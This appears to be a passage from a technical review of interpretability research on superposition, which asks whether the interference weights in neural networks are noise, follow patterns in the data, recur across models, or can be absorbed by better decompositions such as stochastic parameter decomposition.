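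In those networks, anyone could find the real weights by picking the largest ones. That doesn't work in language models. An earlier Anthropic study had found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, whose real and interference weights overlapped in size. To reproduce the overlap, Olah and colleagues designed a harder task, in which the correct outputs are

y = ReLU(Ax + v).

Here A is a 128 by 128 table made of eight separate blocks. About a tenth of the entries in each block are random numbers between 0 and 1, and all other entries in A are zero. Every entry of v is −0.1. Only about 200 of the 16,384 possible connections are real, and the network has to route them all through 16 dimensions. In the trained networks, the real and interference weights overlapped strongly in size, so no size cut-off could separate them.

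The overlap took some effort to produce. Olah and colleagues found that many choices of A gave quite different results, and they found none that kept all the properties they wanted when they trained the network to convergence. *Matryoshka attribution* reproduced the results reliably only after freezing the matrix that compresses the inputs. The toy network therefore shows that superposition can produce this kind of overlap, but it gives little evidence of how common the overlap is.

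Correlations between features also changed the interference. In another experiment, Olah and colleagues used two groups of 100 features and let only one group be active on any input. Weights between the groups varied more than weights within them, and some were very large and negative. This is probably because a negative weight between two features that never occur together is harmless. It pushes the readout of an inactive feature below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Within a group, the same weight would sometimes weaken a feature that should be active.

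### Strong connections that are never used

Before the toy study, Anthropic researchers had seen signs of interference in a larger model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied an 18-layer language model using a transcoder, a learned set of features that reproduces the output of a model's neurons. One feature promoted the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

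Ameisen and colleagues then checked all the connections of 1,000 features against about 150 million tokens of text. If two features are never active together, a positive connection between them probably has no effect. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. The researchers called this suggestive rather than conclusive, because the sample might have lacked text in which both features are active. Negative weights are harder to judge this way, since a strong negative weight may itself keep the second feature off.

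To filter out unused connections, they multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together, and called the result target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). When they ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top ones were interpretable. A later note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread still uses it to tell similar-looking features apart. But TWERA can also rank a connection highly when its virtual weight is tiny, just because the two features often occur together.

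Olah and colleagues compared TWERA and three other low-compute measures with ΔL in the toy network. The results looked much more promising when they counted each real weight in proportion to its benefit than when they counted all real weights equally. But none of the four measures can show that a connection is harmful, because they don't account for whether the model's predictions were right.

### A language model with every connection written out

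Turner and colleagues chose a model small enough that they could measure the loss directly. It has one layer, with four attention heads (parallel attention mechanisms) and 1,024 ReLU neurons. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. A transcoder with 4,096 features replaces the neurons.

All these parts connect through the residual stream, a list of 256 numbers that each part reads from and adds to. Because the model has no normalisation step to rescale this list, every route through the model is a fixed product of matrices. The inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text, or 5,120 in all. Multiplying out the matrices gives six families of virtual weights.

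| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to output token, directly | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature, directly | 21.0 million |
| Feature to output token | 16.8 million |
| Input to output token, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Input to input, setting the attention scores | 104.9 million |

The last three families are large because each head has its own table. Together, the six families make up the expanded model's roughly 331 million virtual weights. The expanded model produces exactly the same outputs as the original if a correction is added for the transcoder's errors. Turner and colleagues kept this correction but did not score it, so their results don't cover whatever the transcoder missed.

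They adopted the second definition, under which a weight is interference if it is irrelevant or harmful. Deciding this takes two measurements.

**Effectiveness** is how much a weight changes the model's output. Turner and colleagues estimated it with the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive a probability distribution is to small changes in the logits. If a weight changes the logits by the list a, and p is the model's probability for each possible next token, then

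effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)],

where E is the average over the text and Varₚ is the variance weighted by the probabilities p. The result approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight w that leads straight to output token j, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)],

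where s is the activity of the source. For an input token, s is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise.

Because of the factor pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), a large weight can have almost no effect. Suppose a weight of 1 leads to an output with a probability of 20%, and a weight of 3 leads to an output with a probability of one in a million. Each time the source appears, the first weight contributes 0.08 and the second contributes 0.0000045, which is about 18,000 times less even though the weight is three times as large.

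**Helpfulness** is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, the same quantity as ΔL. For a weight that leads straight to an output token, the change in loss at each point in the text is

log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw (if j is the actual next token).

If j is not the next token, the formula has only the first term.

Estimating a weight's helpfulness takes far more data than estimating its effectiveness, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Even weights that were clearly helpful on average raised the loss in many batches of text. Whether a weight counts as interference therefore depends on the text, and a weight that is harmful on English and code might be useful on other text.

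### From "IN" to "utions"

One example in the study is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model completes by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The direct path, which combines the current token and its position, most strongly promotes " Mrs". The attention path most strongly promotes "ely", and the neurons promote "ATION". The model still favours "E" because all three paths score it fairly high.

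The largest direct weight from the token "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the model's training set. The second term in the helpfulness formula therefore never applies, and the first is negative for any positive weight, so removing the weight would lower the loss wherever "IN" occurs.

The harm is tiny because other paths push the probability of "utions" very low. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When ranked by effectiveness instead of size, the top weights all go to upper-case continuations, with "T" first and "E" second.

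Simple arithmetic with illustrative numbers makes it plausible that the largest weight of all is a useless one. Suppose "IN" has real connections to 100 output tokens, each of strength 1, and that each of the roughly 4,000 other output tokens overlaps with those 100 by about 1/16, with unrelated signs. Each of the others then gets a stray weight of about √100/16, or 0.6. Some will get more by chance, and the largest of these 4,000 weights is likely to exceed 2, which is twice the strength of any real connection.

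A weight's size can still indicate how useful it is, though. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights connect it to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are very helpful, and ranking them by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the order.

Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights lead to pieces of Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves these down, but several harmful weights remain near the top among the helpful ones. So effectiveness can be used to identify weights that barely matter, but not to reliably distinguish harmful weights from helpful ones among the rest.

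### Position weights that cancel

A feature for line breaks in computer code shows a different way to misread a large weight. It activates strongly only on newline tokens, and its strongest activations all occur in lists of declarations, which are common in languages such as Java and C#. Yet its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. The weight from the newline token is small, and the weights from other whitespace tokens are strongly negative. Someone reading the table would conclude that the feature detects certain positions.

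But position also reaches the feature through attention. Turner and colleagues measured both contributions at every position in 271 passages and found that they almost cancel. When the direct contribution rises by 1, the attention contribution falls by 0.993 on average, and this linear relationship accounts for 91% of the variation. Their sum is roughly constant and never supplies more than about 30% of the input the feature needs to become active.

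The signal that activates the feature comes from attention to earlier tokens, such as "public" and ");". Newlines and other whitespace tokens collect similar amounts of this signal, but the other whitespace tokens have negative direct weights and so need more of it to activate the feature. As a result, usually only a newline crosses the threshold. The researchers arrived at this explanation after finding that the most effective and most helpful direct weights were from whitespace and newline tokens.

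Each set of position weights looks meaningful on its own, but their effects almost cancel. The weights are far from random, since unrelated numbers would not produce a slope so close to −1. The paper does not explain how the cancellation arose. The residual stream may carry position information that other parts of the model use, and training may have produced weights that keep it from disturbing this feature.

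Cancellation is also a problem for any method that removes one weight at a time. Removing a direct position weight leaves its counterpart in the attention path uncancelled, so the weight may seem to matter even if removing both would change nothing. *Matryoshka attribution* makes the related objection that ΔL ignores how weights interact when several are removed together. Its method instead learns a ranking by testing whole sets of weights. In the rebuilt toy network, this ranking also ordered the interference weights by helpfulness, which the simpler measures failed to do.

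In the language model, the position weights may have ranked low on effectiveness partly for an unrelated reason. Each position occurs only once in every 1,024 tokens, so a weight from a single position has little effect on an average over all the text.

### How much of the model is interference?

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. They report loss in nats, where a rise of 0.01 means the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. The full model has a loss of 3.38, compared with 8.32 for guessing at random among the 4,096 tokens.

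| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Most of the virtual weights are therefore close to irrelevant, at least in the sense that the model can do without all of them at once. Removing the smallest weights instead of the least effective ones did much more damage at every level of pruning. But keeping only 1% of the expanded model's weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, hurt performance badly.

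Effectiveness values formed a single hump spanning about ten orders of magnitude, with no natural gap to separate real weights from interference. Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights across this range, on a billion tokens each. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, and at the top all the weights were helpful. Within each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

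In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, about 13% had no effect at all, and the remaining 40% or so were harmful. These figures include many weights whose effects are too small to distinguish from zero. The total harm in the sample was only about a thirteenth of the total benefit.

The benefit was also concentrated in a small fraction of the weights.

| Weights to keep | Share of all weights | Number in the full model | Compared with the original's parameters |
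|---|---|---|---|
| All with positive average helpfulness | 47.6% | 158 million | 54 times as many |
| Enough for 99% of the total helpfulness | 13.6% | 45 million | 16 times as many |
| Enough for 90% of the total helpfulness | 2.43% | 8 million | 2.8 times as many |

The last row is the most encouraging, since eight million understandable connections might be easier to study than 2.9 million parameters that each serve many purposes. But the estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and the weights outside the most helpful 2.43% could matter more together than their individual scores suggest. Turner and colleagues did not build a model from only the most helpful 2.43%, because measuring the helpfulness of every weight would have taken too much computation.

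It is unclear whether removing all the harmful weights would improve this language model, as it did the toy network in *Matryoshka attribution*. Scaling the sample up to all 331 million weights gives a total harm of roughly 0.5 nats, and removing that much harm would be a large improvement. But the same calculation gives a total benefit of about 6 nats, more than the 4.94 nats that separate the full model from random guessing. Adding up individual effects therefore gives at best a rough idea of the effect of removing many weights together.

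Whichever row we choose, interference is only part of what makes the table hard to read. Tens of millions of weights have some measurable benefit, and Turner and colleagues suspect that making sense of them will require a better basis. The study covers only one very small model, and some of its transcoder features still respond to several unrelated things. The direct weights from input tokens to output tokens avoid the second problem because both ends are ordinary tokens, so "IN" to "utions" is the study's most secure example of interference.

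### Can a harmful weight follow a rule?

Turner and colleagues established that some weights are harmful, but they did not test whether those weights are random. Their formulas suggest that a harmful weight can be the result of a precise compromise. (The argument below is not from their paper.)

Take a direct weight w from an input token to output token j. Let f be how often the input token occurs, q how often j actually follows it, and p the average probability that the model gives j in those places. For small effects,

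helpfulness ≈ effectiveness + f × w × (q − p).

If training could adjust this weight alone, it would keep changing the weight until the model's average probability matched the real frequency. Then q − p would be zero and helpfulness would equal effectiveness, which is never negative. So if every direct weight could be adjusted separately and training had finished, none would be harmful on the training text. For "utions", where q is zero, training would keep lowering the weight.

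The real model can't do this because the token "IN" has only 256 adjustable numbers of its own, and they affect its weights to all 4,096 outputs. Training settles once 256 weighted sums of the 4,096 output errors are zero, with some extra terms for the attention and neuron paths, so most of the individual errors can remain. Lowering the weight to "utions" would also change the weights to outputs such as "T" and "E", and the harm to those might outweigh the small gain on "utions". The direction for "utions" also has to work for other input tokens, including any that "utions" really does follow.

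In a fully trained model, the rest of the model and the training text could completely determine a harmful weight. Someone who knew both could calculate the weight, although the calculation might be no simpler than training the model. Some of the harm in this model may instead come from incomplete training, because its loss was still falling when training stopped.

The virtual weights from "IN" roughly follow a bell curve, but there is some evidence that their arrangement matters. Harmful weights don't appear among the most effective ones, so training has kept large errors away from the outputs where they would do the most damage. Shuffling all the weights from "IN" might move the value now leading to "utions" to a likely continuation, and the loss would probably rise.

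A fairer random replacement test would shuffle weights only among output tokens that are about equally unlikely after "IN". If the loss stayed the same, the model would not depend on which unlikely token gets which stray weight, even though it depends on keeping large stray weights away from likely tokens. Researchers would have to run this test in the expanded model, because any change to the original parameters that alters one virtual weight also alters others.

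## Does interference follow patterns in the data, and do they recur in other models?

Interference can follow patterns in the data when features are correlated. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together in text, and a network can overlap their directions so that each word strengthens the readout of the other. Networks trained on the same data may then develop similar overlaps, even from different random starting weights. The evidence for this is good in small networks with known features, but weaker for the overlaps that look most like noise, which are between language-model features that seem unrelated.

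### When overlap adds to the signal

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* studies correlated features in the same kind of reconstruction network that Elhage and colleagues used. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction wᵢ, which can have any length, the network reconstructs it as

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Iᵢ + bᵢ), where Iᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ.

The term ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ is the feature's own signal, Iᵢ is the interference and bᵢ is the bias.

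Whether the interference does harm depends on which features are active together. Suppose two features have to share one dimension, and each is either on (1) or off (0). The network could point them the same way with length 1/√2, point them in opposite directions with length 1, or represent only one of them. The table gives the total squared error for each choice, averaged over inputs with at least one feature on. (This example is an illustration and does not come from the paper.)

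| Arrangement | Sum of squared lengths | Error if both are on 90% of the time | Error if both are on 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 1 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Opposite directions | 2 | 1.80 | 0.04 |
| One feature only | 1 | 0.95 | 0.51 |

When the two features point the same way and both are on, each readout gets ½ from its own feature and ½ from the other, which add up to the right answer. If the features rarely appear together, opposite directions work much better, because with a shared direction either feature alone produces two readouts of ½.

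The same idea extends to many features. Their covariance matrix records how each pair varies together, and its rank is the number of independent ways in which the whole set varies. Two features that always match have a covariance matrix of rank 1. Without a ReLU, the best network with m dimensions keeps the m independent directions along which the data vary most, known as the principal components. If the rank is no greater than m, this loses nothing. The reconstruction is exact, so after centring the features on their averages

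Iᵢ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ.

The interference is then exactly proportional to the signal. The squared lengths of the feature directions add up to m, the number of dimensions, so for 1,000 features with a covariance matrix of rank 200 in 200 dimensions, they average 0.2. On average, a feature therefore contributes 20% of its own correct output, and interference supplies the other 80%.

Real data meet the rank condition only approximately. Some variation doesn't fit into m dimensions, and this adds error to the interference. The error is not proportional to the signal. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove part of it, so a network can benefit from some of its interference and filter out some of the rest.

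Weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours the constructive arrangement. To represent 1,000 features at full strength and filter out the interference, a network needs directions with lengths close to 1, so the squared lengths add up to about 1,000. In the constructive arrangement, they add up to only 200. Weight decay can therefore push a network towards constructive overlap even if it has a ReLU and could have filtered out the interference.

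### Correlated words

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* first tests this on 12 made-up features that are correlated in a cycle, like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle that matched the correlations. With six to ten dimensions, it put them in opposite pairs instead, probably because six dimensions are just enough for six pairs. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own. The same correlations can therefore produce an obvious pattern, a different pattern or none, depending on how many dimensions the network has.

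The main experiment uses the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing common function words. Each of about 1.6 million training inputs lists which words appear in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. A network with 200 dimensions grouped the words by meaning, with clusters for sports, proper names and verbs. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

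How well the network reconstructs a word can depend heavily on the other words in the input. When "Beatles" was the only word, the network reconstructed it at almost zero strength. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal.

"Christmas" on its own had a readout of about 0.2 instead of 1, and adding "December" raised it. The contributions from all 12 months nearly cancelled, so a passage that listed every month did not falsely activate "Christmas". Because the network relies on context, it reconstructs such words poorly when they appear in unusual contexts.

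Constructive interference alone was rarely enough to recover a word. In a network with 800 dimensions, a readout without a ReLU could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while another 4,073 words needed the ReLU. The remaining words, more than half of the vocabulary, presumably fell short of the paper's threshold with or without the ReLU.

The researchers found similar clusters and circles when they used a different collection of web text, and in a small transformer trained to report which words had already appeared. They can't fully explain when a network will exploit interference and when it will filter it out. A regular arrangement doesn't prove that correlations caused it. They trained another network to give the relative positions of pairs of US cities, a task that requires the cities' coordinates. The data had no correlations between the cities, but the network still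 learned something close to a map.

Under Olah and colleagues' loss-based definition, the constructive overlaps in these results are not interference, because removing them would raise the loss. An analyst who dismissed every unexpected overlap as damage from compression would therefore discard useful ones. But the paper reporting these results doesn't test whether the remaining, non-constructive error has any pattern.

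### Overlaps between seemingly unrelated features

Gong and colleagues looked for overlaps between features with no obvious connection, unlike "December" and "Christmas". They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a large set of features that can reconstruct a model's activations with only a few active at a time. Each SAE for Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small had 32,768 features. One language model wrote a short description of each feature, and another converted the descriptions into lists of numbers to compare. The researchers treated two features as unrelated if the similarity of their descriptions fell below a cutoff, and ran the analysis with four cutoffs, from 0.40 down to 0.15.

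The researchers then changed the activity of one feature in a pair and measured whether the model's predictions moved towards words associated with the other feature. The shift tended to be larger when the two features' directions overlapped more. This held at every cutoff and in regressions that adjusted for the similarity of the descriptions. Randomly chosen features served as a baseline. Descriptions from a different language model led to the same conclusion in the one layer they checked. The effects were much smaller in GPT-2-Small than in Pythia-70M.

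This part of the study confirms that overlaps affect a model's output, but random overlaps would do that too. Evidence against randomness has to come from overlaps that recur in different models. So Gong and colleagues tested whether overlapping features from the two small models predicted effects in Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-9B, three larger models from other developers.

One set of tests compared words tied to strongly overlapping features with a random baseline. The measure was how often words from a target category, such as places, rose into the model's 30 most likely predictions. The table gives the difference from the baseline in percentage points.

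| Target category | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | +2.5 | +2.1 | +3.7 |
| Numbers | +1.3 | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| Science | +2.1 | +0.3 | +6.0 |
| People | +2.3 | +0.3 | +2.3 |
| Animals | +1.9 | +2.6 | +1.4 |
| Emotions | −1.4 | +0.4 | +4.5 |
| Colours | +1.0 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| Times | −0.4 | +1.5 | −0.8 |

The baseline rates ranged from 7% to 42%, so most of these differences are modest. Fifteen of the 24 are statistically significant, and all 15 are positive. Strongly overlapping features also did better than weakly overlapping ones in 18 of the 24 cases, compared with about 12 expected by chance, though the cases are not independent because the same word lists were used for all three models. The tendency looks real but small.

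The tendency was no clearer in the two small models the overlaps came from, where words tied to strongly overlapping features beat the baseline significantly in only eight of 16 cases. If shared overlaps caused the effects, we would expect the small models to show them at least as consistently as the large ones.

### Are the pairs really unrelated?

A one-sentence description can easily miss a connection between two features, so Gong and colleagues used two language models to look for connections in 459,229 strongly overlapping pairs that appeared in both small models and had dissimilar descriptions. At least one language model found a plausible connection in 27.7% of the pairs. Some of these connections were based on spelling. For example, one pair combined playing cards with economics research, apparently because "Card" is also an economist's surname.

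The judges often disagreed. One found connections in 9.5% of the pairs and the other in 26.8%, so the true share is uncertain.

In a second, better-controlled check, the researchers matched 3,800 overlapping pairs with pairs whose descriptions were about equally similar but whose directions barely overlapped. They then asked a language model which pair was more closely related, and it chose the overlapping pair 64.3% of the time. If the descriptions had captured all the relevant meaning, the figure should have been close to 50%, so the overlapping pairs tended to be more closely related than their descriptions showed.

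Gong and colleagues conclude that most of the shared overlaps are stable but opaque to human intuition. Some may instead have ordinary explanations that were missing from the descriptions and unnoticed by the judges. Such an explanation would still count against randomness, but it would make the overlap less mysterious. The "Card" pair, for example, would be one string of letters with two meanings.

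Some matches could also be accidental, because a set of 32,768 features contains about 537 million pairs and the criterion for matching a pair in one model to a pair in the other was fairly loose. The number of accidental matches could be estimated by shuffling the feature descriptions in one model and repeating the search.

### Does the overlap cause the effect?

Gong and colleagues also tested directions calculated from gradients, which measure how a model's activations respond to small changes in particular input words. The effects were about ten times larger than with the SAE directions, but their size barely depended on the measured overlap. The target feature's own gradient direction had less effect than those of the supposedly unrelated features.

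They suggest this is because the gradients have no direct link to the overlaps between SAE features, and because SAE features are themselves somewhat arbitrary. That may well be true, but it also makes the gradient experiment poor evidence that overlap causes the effect.

This matters for the larger models, because Gong and colleagues tested those only with gradients and text, not with SAE directions. For places, names and emotions, the gradient method put related words in the top ten predictions more than 95% of the time. But the researchers had tuned the method's strength, and in the small models a strong effect did not require a strong overlap. The text-based results in the table are therefore more informative, despite their small size.

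Gong and colleagues summarise the work on a conference slide by saying that superposition in large language models "is NOT random". The results suggest that some overlaps recur across models, which would not happen if each model's overlaps were drawn independently at random. They don't establish how much of the total interference recurs, or that the interference has a short description.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

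Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition could explain this if correlations between features strongly influence how networks arrange them. Two networks trained on similar data would then have similar overlaps between features, and so similar weaknesses.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this in small networks that had to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. A narrow layer forced the classes to share dimensions. The researchers varied the correlations in the training data and, in each condition, compared 45 pairs of networks with different random seeds.

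| Correlations in the data | Overlaps in networks with different seeds | Adversarial examples that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | Highly variable | 5% |
| Classes linked in pairs | Partly similar | 33% |
| All classes linked in a cycle | Nearly identical | 98% |

In a network with different overlaps, some of the interference terms that an adversarial example exploits change sign, so their sum shrinks. When the narrow layer had one dimension per class, the networks did not need superposition, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

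The input changes that fool a network can look arbitrary to people. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that we should expect this if the changes act on many features that have nothing in common except overlapping directions. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, the changes closely matched predictions calculated from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

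The overlaps also recurred in larger networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on four sets of photographs, with five seeds per configuration, and compared the overlaps between the directions for different classes. Correlations between runs ranged from 0.80 to 0.99. Similar-looking classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to have similar directions. The transfer rates in the table come from the toy networks, though, so they don't show how much of the transfer between image classifiers is due to shared overlaps.

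Superposition is unlikely to be the only cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that it is sufficient to cause them but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis confirmed Elhage and colleagues' link between superposition and vulnerability in toy networks, and found that training a network to resist attacks reduced its superposition. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) traced that reduction to the network dropping features that attacks can easily disrupt. Gorton and Lewis could not determine how much superposition contributed to vulnerability in a real image classifier, because they could measure it only indirectly and could not change it directly.

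In the toy classifiers, classes that were correlated in pairs ended up at right angles, whereas in the word networks the correlated words "December" and "Christmas" overlapped. The pattern of interference probably depends on the task as well as on the correlations. A classifier has to decide which of two active classes has more evidence, and overlap makes that harder, but a reconstruction network has to output both words, so overlap can help.

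### What the random seed still decides

The mismatch between Olah and colleagues' two toy networks is compatible with these results because the networks had uncorrelated features, as did the classifiers for which only 5% of adversarial examples transferred. When features are correlated, fewer arrangements are equally good, so training runs with different seeds are more likely to reach the same one.

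A simple model gives a rough estimate of the seed's effect on the overlaps. Suppose each overlap is the sum of a part that is the same in every run and a part that is unrelated from run to run. The correlation between two runs then equals the shared part's fraction of the variance, so the image classifiers' correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 would mean the seed accounts for only 1% to 20% of the variance.

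The seed may determine much more of the interference in a language model. The image classifiers had at most a few hundred classes, and the data contained plenty of information about their similarities. A language model has many thousands of features, and most pairs of rare ones almost never appear together. The data might force the months into a circle but hardly affect how "March" overlaps with a feature for a particular kind of software error. The larger, more meaningful overlaps would then recur from run to run, while many of the small ones would depend on the seed.

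Rotating a model's feature directions changes them all but leaves their overlaps unchanged, so comparing raw directions can't show whether the same interference recurs in other models. McCann (2026), in *Features of SAEs are universal*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. In most layers, an SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess. After McCann rotated those activations to match the copy the SAE was trained on, the same SAE captured 85% to 99% of their variance. The rotations looked like random draws. The copies could therefore have very similar overlaps even though their directions seemed unrelated.

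However, random numbers with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 94% to 98% on the same measure. A high score therefore shows that the broad pattern of variation is similar, but individual overlaps could still differ.

Turner and colleagues' small language model would allow a more direct test. Its direct weights connect ordinary tokens, which are the same in every run, so researchers could train several copies from different seeds and compare the weights without matching up features. If the useless weight from "IN" to "utions" were large in every copy, its size would probably come from the text or the training procedure. If it varied widely while the useful weights from "IN" to "T" and "E" stayed about the same, the seed would be the more likely source.

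## Can a better decomposition absorb what looks like noise?

Weights that look arbitrary sometimes implement an algorithm that nobody had recognised. The clearest example is small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had worked out what went into the 512 neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together estimate an integral, with each neuron supplying one slice.

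### Neurons as slices of an integral

The networks represent a number a as a point on a circle at angle ka, where the frequency k is a whole number times 2π/59. Most networks use three to five frequencies. The attention layer averages the points for the two inputs, a and b, which gives a point at angle k(a + b)/2 (or directly opposite, which makes no difference to the result). The neurons then have to double this angle, because the network scores each possible answer c by roughly cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest for the right answer.

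Earlier work had confirmed the doubling only by running the network on every input. Yip and colleagues looked for it in the weights. Most neurons respond almost entirely to one frequency. Neuron i shifts the angle by its own phase φᵢ before the ReLU, and its output weight for answer c is proportional to cos(kc + 2φᵢ). The output phase is therefore twice the input phase. With that rule, the sum over neurons approximates the left side of

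∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle. To check the identity, measure the angle θ from the point where the first cosine peaks. The ReLU keeps only the half-circle around that peak, and the part of the second cosine that is antisymmetric about the peak cancels. What remains is cos(k(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, which is ⅔.

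A neuron's phase sets where its slice sits, and the size of its weights sets how wide the slice is. The phases on their own look like random draws. In the network that the researchers examined most closely, the gaps between neighbouring phases at one frequency average 0.054, with a standard deviation of 0.049. The gaps between points scattered independently around a circle would also have a standard deviation about equal to their mean, though the paper doesn't make this comparison. The structure is in the rule that ties each neuron's output weights to its input weights.

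The integral also gives a limit on the error that is quick to compute. Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into x/2, which is linear and easy to tabulate, and |x|/2. For the second part, the curve under the integral never has a slope steeper than 2, so within a slice it can differ from the neuron's value by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these limits takes one pass over the neurons and covers all 3,481 pairs of inputs at once, because a, b and c do not appear in the sum.

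The error bounds are 11 to 16 times the actual errors, largely because the phases are irregular. The sum is too high where the slices crowd together and too low where they thin out. Neighbouring errors partly cancel, but the researchers found no efficient way to calculate by how much. Their explanation accounts for what the neurons compute but not for the exact spacing.

### Structure in the remainder

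The first version of this explanation was also incomplete. The predicted scores include a factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, because the average of two inputs on nearly opposite sides of the circle falls near the centre and the signal almost vanishes. A formula with this factor accounted for 86% of the variation in the real scores, compared with 98% for a formula without it.

Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the part of each neuron's input that the main frequency didn't explain, typically less than 4% of the variance. The largest component of this remainder usually had twice the main frequency, and its phase was twice the main phase plus π. It adds to the right answer's score where the main signal is weakest, so a remainder that could have been dismissed as noise makes the network more reliable.

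The third-largest component followed a similar rule in one case, where its frequency was also three times another main frequency. The phases of the fourth-largest component had no visible pattern.

The explanation holds in many networks but not all. Of 151 networks trained from different seeds, 100 had neurons that consistently used the same main frequency for reading and writing. In those 100, the actual error of the integral was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. Even in these tiny networks, Yip and colleagues did not bound every term in the final scores, leaving out the neurons' biases and the path that bypasses the neurons, among others. They also describe the method as highly labour-intensive, and it depended on someone recognising a trigonometric integral.

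### Splitting weights into parts

Parameter decomposition tries to find such structure automatically. It writes a network's weights as a sum of components, aiming for each component to be simple and for only a few to be necessary on any one input. Braun and colleagues, who introduced the approach, note that it assumes a network's mechanisms add up in this way. They consider whether real networks meet that assumption an empirical question.

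*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduces the compute the approach needs by using rank-one pieces, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so each feature in superposition can have its own piece. A piece is unnecessary on an input if scaling it down by any amount, in any combination with other unnecessary pieces, leaves the network's output unchanged. A second, small network learns to predict which pieces are necessary. During training, the method scales the others down at random and penalises both changes in the output and calling too many pieces necessary.

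Testing combinations of pieces rules out a trivial decomposition. Suppose we make a separate piece for every training input, choosing each one so that it produces the right output by itself, and then add one more piece so that the total equals the original weights. This decomposition reproduces every training output using one piece at a time, but it is only a lookup table. It fails under random scaling because pieces made for other inputs stay partly active and spoil the output.

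The 2025 method almost exactly recovered the known correct decomposition of the reconstruction networks of Elhage and colleagues. Given 20 pieces for a network with five features in two dimensions, it used five, one per feature, and the others shrank to almost nothing. The unwanted overlaps between features need no pieces of their own because the five directions determine them.

The method was less convincing on the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons. It split the input weights into 100 pieces, one per function, each using the same neurons as the original network. But it left the output weights as a single block of rank 50 that was needed on nearly every input.

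One critic objected, in an online discussion of the method, that little can be learned from this about computing with too few neurons. The 100 inputs arrive along 100 independent directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, so any matrix that reads from them can be written exactly as a sum of 100 rank-one pieces, one per input, whatever the network does next. The output weights were the interesting part because they have to turn 50 neurons into 100 answers, but the method did not split them. The method also did not isolate the part of the weights that compensates for the mixing matrix, which Bhagat and colleagues identified as the source of the network's advantage.

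One of the method's developers conceded that the network was a worse test than they had hoped, but defended the undivided block. He thinks a network that computes in superposition usually works best when it applies one linear map to all its neurons, because reading out each result separately adds a lot of noise. The network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained with a fourth-power loss supports this view. Its output weights are close to the pseudoinverse of its input weights, so they form one map that a short rule nearly determines. But that rule relates two matrices, so a method that splits each matrix separately would not reveal it.

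### Ten thousand pieces of a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Random scaling was too weak a test at this size, so the researchers added an optimiser that searches for the most damaging way to scale down the supposedly unnecessary pieces.

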